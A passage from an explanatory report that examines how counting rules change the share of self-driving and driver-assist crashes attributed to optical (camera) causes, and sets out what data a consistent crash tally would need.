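|---|---|---|
| Only a corrected image prevents the crash | 2 | 1 |
| Either a corrected image or better software prevents it | 2 | 0 |
| Only better software prevents it | 3 | 8 |
| No usable sensor data | 1 | 3 |

Eight of the twenty crashes happened in poor light, so an analyst who counts every crash in poor light as optical gets 40%. Counting only crashes that a corrected image would have prevented gives five, or 25%. Four of these happened in poor light, and the fifth happened in good light, when the camera missed a flashing traffic light. Of the other four crashes in poor light, three would have been prevented only by better software, and one has no data.

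Two further choices move the share again.

| Counting rule | Crashes counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Any poor light | 8 of 20 | 40% |
| A corrected image would have prevented it | 5 of 20 | 25% |
| The same, leaving out crashes without data | 5 of 16 | 31% |
| A corrected image would have prevented it, and better software would not | 3 of 20 | 15% |

The same twenty crashes thus support any figure from 15% to 40%. A lidar supplier could quote the highest figure and a company that relies on cameras the lowest, and both would have counted correctly.

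No counting rule can make up for the missing data from four of the crashes. If all four had optical causes, the optical share would rise from 25% to 45%. Leaving them out means assuming that they resemble the others, which is doubtful if, for instance, cars lose their data mainly in violent, high-speed crashes.

Even if the twenty crashes were a random sample, five of twenty would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 11% to 47%. To estimate a share of 25% to within five percentage points, investigators would need to run replay tests on about 290 randomly chosen crashes. Of the crashes covered in earlier sections, only the one in Tempe has a reported re-run of the car's own driving software.

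The rule also affects the real cases. Tempe, Delray Beach, San Antonio, Philadelphia and the Cruise crash in San Francisco all happened in the dark or before sunrise, so the first rule would classify all five as optical, although an optical cause is not the best-supported verdict for any of them. The case for an optical cause is much stronger in the Rimrock crash, but it might not count as optical if its report lists the conditions as "daylight" and "clear".

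### What a consistent tally would record

A useful tally would need the same entries for every crash, including crashes in good light. The table compares these entries with the public reports.

| Entry for each crash | Why it is needed | In NHTSA's public data |
|---|---|---|
| Sun's height and direction, visibility in metres, street lighting | To separate glare and fog from ordinary daylight | Broad categories on the form used until June 2025, none for glare |
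| Sensors and software version | To avoid mixing different systems | Make and model; companies may withhold the version |
| Which sensor data survive | To count undetermined cases openly | A field on data availability, but not the data |
| Distance at which the object became measurable, and distance at which the detector reported it | To separate an optical cause from a learned one | No |
| Tracker output, and any rule or threshold that discarded the object | To identify a design-rule cause | No |
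| Replay results, with the corrections tried | To apply the counting rule | No |
| Verdicts of two investigators working separately | To measure how far the verdict depends on the person | No |
| Miles the same system drove in similar light | To turn counts into rates | Companies don't have to report them |

Two verdicts on each crash matter because experts can disagree about its cause, as they did over the incidents with Volvo's haulage trucks. A tally should include how often the verdicts agreed, along with the share of crashes attributed to each cause.

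A count of causes should also report each type of system separately. Tesla files most of the Level 2 reports, so a single figure for all makers would mostly describe Tesla's cars. If a maker added radar or lidar, the optical share of its failures would probably fall and the learned share would rise, even if its detector had not become any worse.
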